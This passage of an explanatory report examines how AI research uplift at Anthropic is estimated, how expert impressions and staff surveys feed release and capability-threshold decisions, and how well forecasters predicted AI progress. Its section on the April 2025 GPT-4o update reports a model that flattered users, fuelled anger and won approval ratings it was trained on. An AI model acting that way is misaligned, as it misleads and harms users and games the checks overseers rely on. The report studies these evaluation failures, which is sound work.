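But if nobody much needs the dashboard, she would never have built it by hand. To be equally useful without AI, she would only have to do the experiments in 40 hours instead of 60, which means working 1.5 times as fast. The company could also hire other people to share the experiments. Because they would have to explain things to one another and wait for each other's results, it might take two people to match her. Her uplift is 4, 1.5 or 2, and she could honestly give any of these answers in a poll that didn't define the term.

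Measurements based on computer records can also overstate how much a model helps. METR (2026) analysed how seven of its own technical staff used Claude Code in January 2026, and estimated that it sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real uplift. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long the work of 41 contributors to OpenAI's Codex would have taken without AI. The estimate exceeded 24 hours for 8% of contributor-days in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI likewise calls its estimates an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the contributors would have built less or built it differently.

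Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that Mythos Preview was as useful as making Anthropic's employees work about 1.55 times as fast. He thought well-informed employees would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. If he came to believe the speed-up was really fourfold, he would halve his median estimate of the time until AI matches people at AI research, from five years to two and a half.

Greenblatt and METR also disagree about whom to ask. METR recommends surveying managers and productivity researchers. Greenblatt would rather ask employees who understand the definitions in detail and are interested in forecasting, even if they aren't a representative sample. Neither proposal removes the main difficulty, because managers, like employees, haven't seen how the same week would have gone without AI.

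### From faster staff to faster progress

Greenblatt also worked out what a true fourfold speed-up would do to the pace of AI progress. Researchers need computing power to run their experiments, and they can't get four times as much done if they have to wait for the same number of chips. He therefore assumes that

R = L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where R is the pace of research into better methods, L is how many times faster the staff work, and C is how many times more computing power they have for experiments. The exponents add up to 1, so if staff speed and computing power both quadruple, research also goes four times as fast. If only the staff speed up,

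R = 4^0.55 ≈ 2.14.

Better methods are only part of AI progress. He attributes about two-thirds of it to them and the other third to larger training runs, which faster staff would not speed up. The overall pace becomes

P = (2/3) × 2.14 + 1/3 ≈ 1.76,

or about 1.75, as he puts it. By the same formula, staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast for progress to double.

This explains much, but not all, of the apparent contradiction in the system card. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress in this way would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40-fold. At that level, Greenblatt's formula gives progress more than five times as fast, rather than twice. He only trusts the formula for increases below about 30-fold, but he was still very sceptical that Anthropic could mean the same thing by uplift as he did.

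The result depends heavily on the exponent for staff speed, and Greenblatt considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too. He also ignores the possibility that discoveries may get harder as the easy ones run out.

Thomas Kwa of METR estimated the uplift in a different way, from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's figure that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives an uplift of

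8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

Kwa then considered why this estimate might be too high. AI may use more lines to do the same job, and in METR's first trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code when AI was allowed. Staff may also write more code that is barely useful or that they just enjoy writing. The estimate falls to about 2 after a rough correction for wordiness and an allowance for AI helping less with the most important code. His central estimate was 2.5, though he notes that others at METR disagree.

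The next table puts all three estimates of staff speed into Greenblatt's formula, with each of the exponents he considers plausible.

| Estimate of staff speed-up | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt) | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 2.5 (Kwa) | 1.21 | 1.44 | 1.60 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff poll) | 1.34 | 1.76 | 2.09 |

Kwa's figure is for a slightly later period than the other two and covers only help from coding agents. Even so, people who follow AI research closely, writing within a few months of one another, gave estimates that imply anything from a slight acceleration to a doubling.

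### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR then had a chance to compare staff opinion with Anthropic's own data. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They examined benchmark results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

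Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of a capability index, a single score estimated from many benchmarks so that models from different dates can be compared. The score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

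Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or because rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the first explanation is right, the real acceleration was smaller than it appeared.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Interviewees told METR that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although some had seen "signs of life".

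Anthropic's official opinion was close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR, its evaluator, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. By then the two differed mainly over whether to call such a number "about two" or "less than two". The wording matters because Anthropic uses a doubling as a safety threshold.

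Their agreement would be more reassuring if METR's evidence had been independent of Anthropic. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied the data and the people to interview, and could remove anything that was not already public. METR says in the opening note of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can examine the benchmark trend but have to trust METR's judgement on the rest.

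The report surprised many people who follow the subject closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. That range fits his estimate for Mythos Preview, since the table gives 1.18 for staff who work 1.55 times as fast.

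METR's figures don't settle whether Anthropic's staff were right in April and Greenblatt was wrong. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make it 1.8 times as fast. Working backwards from that with Greenblatt's formula gives a staff speed-up of about 4.2, almost exactly the figure from the Slack poll. But the result is very sensitive to METR's estimate. If the true acceleration is 1.3, the staff speed-up is only about 1.75, and if it is 3, the speed-up is more than nine. Anthropic's staff were also using stronger models by October, and there was already some AI help in METR's comparison period. Even if the poll's fourfold gain was a good estimate of something, it may not have been the speed of the staff.

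## What happens when developers act on experts' impressions?

Developers ask their staff and outside specialists about a new model partly to decide whether it is safe to release. OpenAI once overruled testers who felt uneasy about an update and regretted it within days. Anthropic has relied on its employees' impressions to judge whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability.

### The update that felt slightly off

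On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

OpenAI had tested the update with sets of questions on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and with safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. It had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Experienced model designers at OpenAI had also spent time talking to the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks".

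The model generally did well on the test questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the release process included no test for it. OpenAI released the model on the strength of the test results, despite the testers' vague feeling that something was wrong.

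By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as OpenAI wanted. Late that night the company changed the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before every conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed, because it measured success partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just added a signal based on those ratings to the model's training. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good for people. OpenAI thinks the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

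The expert testers had a different standard because they knew OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. Their impressions deserved attention because they could notice a fault that the other checks all tended to miss.

Hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. In an invented example, one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers express unease about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. When they express unease, the chance that the update is faulty is

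(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 23%.

The testers' unease raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 23%, so the update is still probably fine. But if releasing a faulty update does five times as much damage as delaying a sound one for further tests, and those tests would find the fault, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 20%. The testers' unease is therefore enough to change the decision, even though they can't say what is wrong.

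OpenAI called its decision "the wrong call" and said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected people to notice little difference.

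These promises leave the hardest part to judgement, since OpenAI didn't say how many testers must be uneasy, or how uneasy, before it would hold a model back. In November 2026 it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which several early testers thought was terrible. An unpleasant manner is a much smaller fault than encouraging someone's anger, and people were getting good work out of Astra, so holding it back would have denied them a useful model.

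### Sixteen employees and a capability threshold

In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a capability threshold for AI research. The worry was that a model able to do researchers' jobs could greatly speed up AI development, or do dangerous research in other fields. Earlier models had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of how well a model works on its own, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

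METR examined the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an L4, Anthropic's grade for entry-level researchers, within three months. Respondents were to assume only modest improvements to the model's tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it carry out tasks). The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

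Five of the 16 initially chose something else. Anthropic messaged them directly to clarify what they meant. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold as defined, but warned that such assessments would become "substantially more ambiguous" in future.

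That conclusion was slightly overstated. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered that the model fell short. The company thought this person "was clearly answering something different". METR considered it more accurate to report that, after the follow-up, 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one had not directly answered. It expected Anthropic to correct its report and to add the word "modest", which Anthropic had left out when describing the scaffolding improvements that the question assumed.

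### METR's objections

The survey's answer scale was one of its most serious problems. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher had to give the same answer as someone who thought the chance was 49%. METR calls this a significant issue because Anthropic was using the survey to show that the risk was very low.

METR also doubted that employees could judge such things accurately. It had run the trial in which programmers thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. The question about Opus 4.6 was arguably harder, because employees had to judge what the model could do with tools that nobody had built yet. METR was especially sceptical that people could estimate this for a model they had not used much.

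The survey's wording may have pushed employees towards reassuring answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stronger safeguards, and its opening sentence described the survey as one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" that level. The crucial question was in a table labelled as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR sees nothing improper in explaining a survey's purpose, but thinks the table's label may have anchored people to the expected answer.

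Following up only the five who had implied a higher risk could also bias the result. People may feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, which gave it no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But selective follow-ups can distort a survey even without pressure. If two of the five and two of the other 11 had misunderstood the question, correcting everyone would leave the number implying a higher risk at five, while correcting only the first group would reduce it to three. Anthropic could have avoided this by contacting all 16, or by picking people at random from both groups.

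METR considered the framing, the follow-ups and the small sample minor issues, but it had more serious reservations about the argument that Anthropic based on the survey. One was that AI can speed up research enormously without replacing researchers. If models did all the programming, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could become dangerously fast even though no model had passed the test of replacing an employee.

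Anthropic had also used AI research as an early indicator for other fields, assuming that models would become dangerous in AI research first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, such as a comparison of how models and human experts perform in different sciences. METR had not investigated the question deeply because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons.

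### What no votes out of sixteen can show

A survey of 16 people can miss a substantial minority. If Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random from a larger staff, and a share p of that staff believed the model met the threshold, the chance of finding nobody who believed it would be

(1 − p)¹⁶.

This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17.

Even if all 16 had clearly said no, up to about 17% of the staff could have held the opposite view (a 95% upper bound). Counting only the 15 clear answers raises that bound to about 18%. In the original answers, the proportion was five out of 16, or 31%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 59%.

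The 17% is not the probability that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that it could, they would all have chosen the lowest answer, and Anthropic would have counted nobody who believed the model met the threshold. The count would have been the same if they had all thought the chance was 0.1%.

More respondents would not solve this. If 1,600 employees answered and none disagreed, the upper bound on the share who disagree would fall to about 0.2%, but Anthropic still couldn't tell a chance of 1% from one of 49%. That is a good reason to worry more about the answer scale than about the sample. The employees could also all underestimate the model if nobody at the company had yet found the best way to use it.

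### Right for other reasons

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately shared an analysis of how staff used the model, results from its capability index and examples of the model's mistakes. This made METR less worried, but it still needed the outside evidence to be confident. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

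Months of public use can't justify a release, though, because nobody has that evidence when the developer decides. Anthropic's conclusion was probably correct, but its evidence at the time was thin. METR sent its review to Anthropic on 27 April, more than two months after the model's launch.

METR suggested that the next survey let respondents choose an answer such as "below 1%" or give any percentage. It also suggested that Anthropic ask more people, word the questions neutrally, and report what access the respondents had to the model and for how long. Finally, METR recommended tracking things that might change before a model could replace anyone, such as how efficiently new methods use computing power and how much the company spends on the various inputs to AI research.

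The review is limited as outside scrutiny because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. METR wants to end that arrangement, though Anthropic removed nothing in this case. The review also relied on METR's access to the exact questions, which readers of Anthropic's report could not see. Without that access, nobody outside the company would have learned how the crucial table was labelled.

### From a survey to daily use

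Anthropic surveyed its staff again in April 2026, for Claude Mythos Preview. This time one of 18 thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, according to its system card. By the same calculation as before, the true share could be as high as 24%. Even if the two surveys had asked exactly the same question, one vote would be too little to show that opinion had changed.

But the survey was no longer the main evidence. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview extensively in their daily work and explored where it could automate that work. Anthropic decided that the model was below the threshold mainly because, in that use, it did not seem close to being able to substitute for research scientists and engineers, "especially relatively senior ones". The reference to seniority matters because the question about Opus 4.6 had concerned entry-level researchers, who are easier to replace.

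Daily use is in some ways better evidence than a survey, because staff give the model real tasks over weeks and can check whether an apparent success lasts. Anthropic reported that early claims of large gains from Mythos Preview had not held up. A survey in the first week could have recorded those claims as fact. Staff also reported an average fourfold productivity gain, which is compatible with the decision because a tool can make people much faster without being able to do their jobs alone.

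However, people adapt to a model's limits. An engineer who has seen a model fail at planning experiments will stop asking it to plan them, so she may not notice when its successor can. Staff also know that if a model crosses a threshold, the company could add safeguards or delay the release. This might bias their judgements in either direction, since some may want the model released and others may want the company to be more careful.

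For Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic again cited daily use, together with failures drawn from 886 uses of the model. These failures are much more specific than an overall impression because they show what kinds of mistakes the model makes, but they don't show how often it makes them. Junior researchers also misread instructions and run the wrong experiment, so a fair comparison would give new employees similar tasks and count their mistakes too. If Anthropic had chosen the 886 uses at random and graded every one, it could have estimated the model's failure rate to within about three percentage points, but it would still have needed the human rate to decide whether the model could replace anyone.

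METR's own tests supported Anthropic's judgement. METR noticed that Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. In a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It added that a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

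These faults are hard to capture in a benchmark because someone has to know what a good choice would have been. An experienced researcher can recognise that a model has spent a week improving the wrong number, even if every step was competent. This is a strong reason to keep asking experts, and a reason to ask them what went wrong and how often, which is more useful than a yes-or-no answer.

Anthropic gave a similar verdict on Mythos 5.1 in September. It judged the model "well below" human researchers and wrote in the system card that the model's ability to speed up research inside the company was in line with current trends. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already included updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Under the AI research threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress now mattered, which partly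 answers METR's objection that research could accelerate dangerously while people kept their jobs.

### The decision on Mythos 5.2

After the change, the argument was about how fast the company was moving rather than whether a model could replace a researcher. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the autonomy threshold. Its system card of 9 November included METR's opinion that the model was a substantial step forward but probably could not fully automate AI research.

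METR had formed that opinion in September, before completing its much more thorough study of how much AI was speeding up the company's work. So when it published its summary of Mythos 5.2, it referred readers to that study for its broader view. The study covers the early snapshot that METR had tested, under the name "Model 3 Early".

METR's two verdicts are compatible, because a model can be unable to run a research programme alone and still help a company improve its models about twice as fast, as METR estimated Anthropic was doing. But their consequences differ. The September verdict suggests that Mythos 5.2 was well short of full automation, while the later one puts Anthropic close to the doubling described in its new threshold.

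Mowshowitz objected to the decision under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here", citing METR's recent estimate of about 1.9 times. He tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) was still low. But two days earlier he had written that a naive extrapolation might put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. He acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

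The disagreement is partly about what to do when an estimate is close to a threshold. If the median estimate is 1.9 and the range from 1.3 to 3 is a 90% interval, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. (This assumes that the logarithm of the acceleration is normally distributed, and METR did not describe its range as a 90% interval.) A company that acts only when it thinks a threshold has probably been crossed would do nothing, while one that acts unless it is confident that the threshold has not been crossed would add safeguards.

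Mowshowitz has the better argument if the threshold is meant to give an early warning, because waiting for a precise estimate could mean acting too late. In Anthropic's favor, METR's figure was very uncertain, and METR attributed only part of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't assess the dispute much further because of Anthropic's redactions. According to METR, the company said it redacted the information to avoid helping other AI developers move faster.

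### The strongest model the biologists had seen

For biology, Anthropic also asks outside specialists, who don't share its staff's habits of using the models. According to Anthropic's system card, biologists who assessed Mythos 5 considered it the strongest model they had evaluated but found it rarely original. Either finding could mislead if quoted alone, since the first would support an excited headline about dangerous AI and the second might suggest that the model was harmless.

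Anthropic gave more weight to the lack of originality. Its second biology threshold, CB-2, concerns the development of new weapons, so a model does not cross it just by being better than earlier models at finding and explaining existing research. This is a reasonable reading of the threshold, but Anthropic soon became less confident that its models fell below it. In September it placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 only "with some uncertainty".

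The specialists' trials of Mythos 5.2 in November showed much the same combination of skill and poor judgement. Anthropic considered the model highly capable of supporting literature reviews and computational analysis, but it cited papers that had little to do with the problem and treated minor variations on existing work as more novel than they were. Anthropic called these failures "subtle yet pervasive". A beginner might miss them, so it matters that experts read the work. The teams also had operational problems, some of which may have come from the software they were using rather than the model.

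A model's lack of originality is less reassuring when the user is a specialist, who can supply the idea, discard irrelevant papers and leave the reading and analysis to the model. The highest-rated report in the trials came from a team of bacteriophage experts, which fits this concern, though one team's result is weak evidence. A safety decision therefore needs to consider both whether the model has good ideas of its own and what a capable team can do with it.

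Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, but wanted to know what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. In the trials, the graders' estimate of how long the work would have taken without the model had nearly doubled since Opus 5.5, while the feasibility scores were still very low. The same trials could therefore be read as showing a large advance or little danger, depending on which measure the reader used. If a developer doesn't say beforehand which measure counts, it can explain almost any result afterwards.

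Mowshowitz was not convinced that this method would catch a dangerous change in advance, and he also worried about a series of small steps. If each model is 20% more useful than the last, and reviewers are alarmed only by a 50% jump, no release will alarm them, even though the model will be about twice as useful after four releases (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). Reviewers could guard against this by comparing every new model with the same old one, and by having the same specialists regrade some old reports without telling them which model had helped to write them.

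## Was the model better than experts had predicted?

Comparing each new model with the same old one keeps reviewers' standards steady. Writing down a forecast before the release keeps a record of their expectations, which people often misremember. In 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the probability of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow. Weeks or months later, they asked the students to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, most students remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had.

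After a strong model is released, an expert who tends to remember her predictions as more accurate than they were will think that she saw it coming. One who enjoys a dramatic story may instead remember expecting less than she did. A written forecast prevents both errors if it specifies a measurable result, a date and a probability, such as a 30% chance that some model will score above 60% on a particular benchmark by the end of the year. A prediction that the next model will be "a big step" is too vague to check.

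### Measuring surprise

If a forecaster gave an outcome a probability p and it happened, her surprise in bits is

surprise = −log₂ p.

An event that a forecaster gave a 50% chance carries one bit of surprise if it happens, compared with about 3.3 bits at 10% and 6.6 at 1%. Her total over many questions is a fair score, where lower is better, because she can expect the lowest total only by reporting the probabilities she believes. A single surprise doesn't prove that her forecast was bad. If she gives 10% to each of 30 events, she should expect about three of them to happen.

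Any exact benchmark score is unlikely beforehand, so it makes more sense to ask what probability she gave to a score at least that high. Suppose that her median forecast is 60 and that she gives a 50% chance to the range from 50 to 70. If her uncertainty follows a normal curve, its standard deviation is 10/0.674 ≈ 14.8 points. A score of 79 is then

(79 − 60) / 14.8 ≈ 1.28

standard deviations above her median, at the 90th percentile of her forecast. She gave a 10% chance to a score that high, so her surprise is 3.3 bits. A more confident forecaster with the same median but a range from 55 to 65 would have given it only about 0.5%, or 7.6 bits. Knowing only that both of them expected 60 would not be enough to tell how surprised either should be.

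### What the forecasters expected

In 2022, before ChatGPT existed, a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the first 38 known outcomes. Four of the questions concerned AI: when a system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and how well models would do on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, and the corresponding surprise in bits.

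| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold standard in July 2025 | 8.6% (3.5 bits) | 2.3% (5.4 bits) |
| MATH score | 21.4% (2.2 bits) | 9.3% (3.4 bits) |
| MMLU score | 25% (2.0 bits) | 7.2% (3.8 bits) |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% (1.2 bits) | 20.1% (2.3 bits) |

The superforecasters' total is 15 bits, compared with 9 for the specialists. If the four outcomes were independent, 15 bits would mean that the superforecasters had given the combination a one in 32,000 chance. But general progress in language models drove all four, so the result was closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones.

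The specialists did better than the superforecasters on AI, but this may be partly because specialists expect fast progress in their own fields. They were also more optimistic about climate technology, which made their forecasts there less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Across questions in the specialists' own fields, the two groups were about equally accurate.

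Educated members of the public did far worse than both, equivalent to about the 3rd percentile of participants. Yet individual participants failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it didn't beat the algorithm either.

The Forecasting Research Institute now asks for forecasts more often. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make monthly forecasts about AI. Superforecasters and members of the public answer questions too. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the eighth round was the first in which the panel repeated one of its original questions. Repeating questions shows how opinions change without relying on anyone's memory.

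The panellists disagreed much more than their median forecasts suggest. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecasts for a hard programming benchmark were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. A new model could therefore astonish the typical panellist while roughly matching what many others expected.

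Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared recent forecasts with what had happened by October. He was a member of the panel, and the comparison included his own forecasts. For the first two measures in the table, his forecasts were more optimistic than most but still far too low.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
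| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by METR | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. He suggests that it would have been pretty accurate to assume that whatever leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months. That rule is hard to test, though, because leaders seldom give probabilities with their predictions.

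Comparing forecasts with outcomes before the deadline also biases the comparison towards finding that people were too cautious. In October, a forecast for December can already be proved too low, but it can't yet be proved too high. This bias can't explain a miss as large as 32% against 94%, but it is a reason to wait before ranking the forecasters. When Epoch AI scored forecasts for 2025 after the deadline, it found a benchmark on which forecasters had expected too much, though it thought the miss might be due to chance.

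Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. He points out that AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which settles another. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027, so it represented 3.8 bits of surprise for him. He had expected a bigger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. Forecasts about the economy were more accurate, as most people correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now.

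### One scale for many benchmarks

A forecast about one benchmark becomes useless once models saturate it. A capability index avoids this by combining many benchmarks, so that easy ones can separate weak models and hard ones can separate strong models. Epoch AI's version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, gives every model m an ability C_m and every benchmark b a difficulty D_b. A logistic curve then links them to the score:

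score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_b (C_m − D_b))).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The number a_b describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The formula is close to the Bradley–Terry model behind the Arena rankings, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if enough other models share benchmarks with both.

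Suppose that an old model has an ability of 140 and its successor 148, and that a_b is 0.15 for three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 125 | 90% | 97% |
| Medium | 144 | 35% | 65% |
| Hard | 165 | 2% | 7% |

The improvement in ability is the same in every row, but a reviewer who looked only at the medium benchmark would report a leap, while one who looked only at the hard benchmark would say both models had failed. Todd thinks he made a similar mistake in his own forecasts by not fully appreciating that, with steady progress, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. On the logistic curve, a rise from 10% to 20% equals one from 2% to about 4.4%, so his rule is nearly exact at low scores.

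An index reduces each model to one number, which hides the kind of uneven profile that made GPT-6.2 Astra so divisive. That number also depends on which benchmarks the index includes. Anthropic's version uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's because the two datasets have little in common.

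### A large advance can be on trend

If ability has been rising by b points a year, the expected ability of a model released at time t is

C_expected = C₀ + b × (t − t₀),

where C₀ is the level of the trend line at the starting date t₀. A model is ahead of the trend if its actual ability is higher than this by more than models usually scatter around the line.

Anthropic's models were gaining about 15.6 points a year on its index before the changes described below. At that pace, the eight-point gain in the table takes about six months. A model that nearly doubled its predecessor's score on the medium benchmark after six months would be on trend. The same gain after two months would be three times the usual pace.

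The verdict also depends on when the trend starts. In August 2025, shortly after the launch of GPT-5, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked at how quickly METR's time horizon was doubling. The doubling time had been around 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Suppose that the best model can manage tasks of one hour. A year later, the three rates would give

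2^(365/210) ≈ 3.3 hours, 2^(365/185) ≈ 3.9 hours and 2^(365/135) ≈ 6.5 hours.

A model with a five-hour horizon would be well ahead of the two older trends and behind the newest. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that 2025 might bring far faster progress, with a horizon of eight hours by August. Progress that year was disappointing by comparison, although he judged it to be perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate.

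Todd blames many of his low forecasts on uncertainty about which starting date to use for the trend. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace since 2024 would last. He often forecast something halfway between that pace and the slower earlier one, but the faster pace continued.

### Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Gemini 4 Argon

In April 2026, Anthropic described Mythos Preview's benchmark results as "a striking leap" and its gains as above the previous trend. To measure the difference, the company fitted one line to its models' index scores before a chosen turning point and another to the scores after it. With the turning point at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the turning point at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3.

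Both calculations imply a gain of about 11 points by April, which would have taken eight or nine months at the old pace. The results differ so much because one spreads the gain over four and a half months and the other over two. The higher figure depends almost entirely on a single model. That model's date is also debatable, because Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend line. Anthropic said it didn't know whether the steeper trend would continue.

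A steeper line alone isn't enough to tell why progress sped up. Anthropic attributed the gains to human research after interviewing the people involved to confirm that they had not had significant help from AI. The cause mattered because Anthropic's threshold concerned AI that compresses two years of progress into one. The staff knew better than anyone how they had made their discoveries, but METR's first productivity trial is a reason not to rely too heavily on people's own estimates of how much AI has helped them. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

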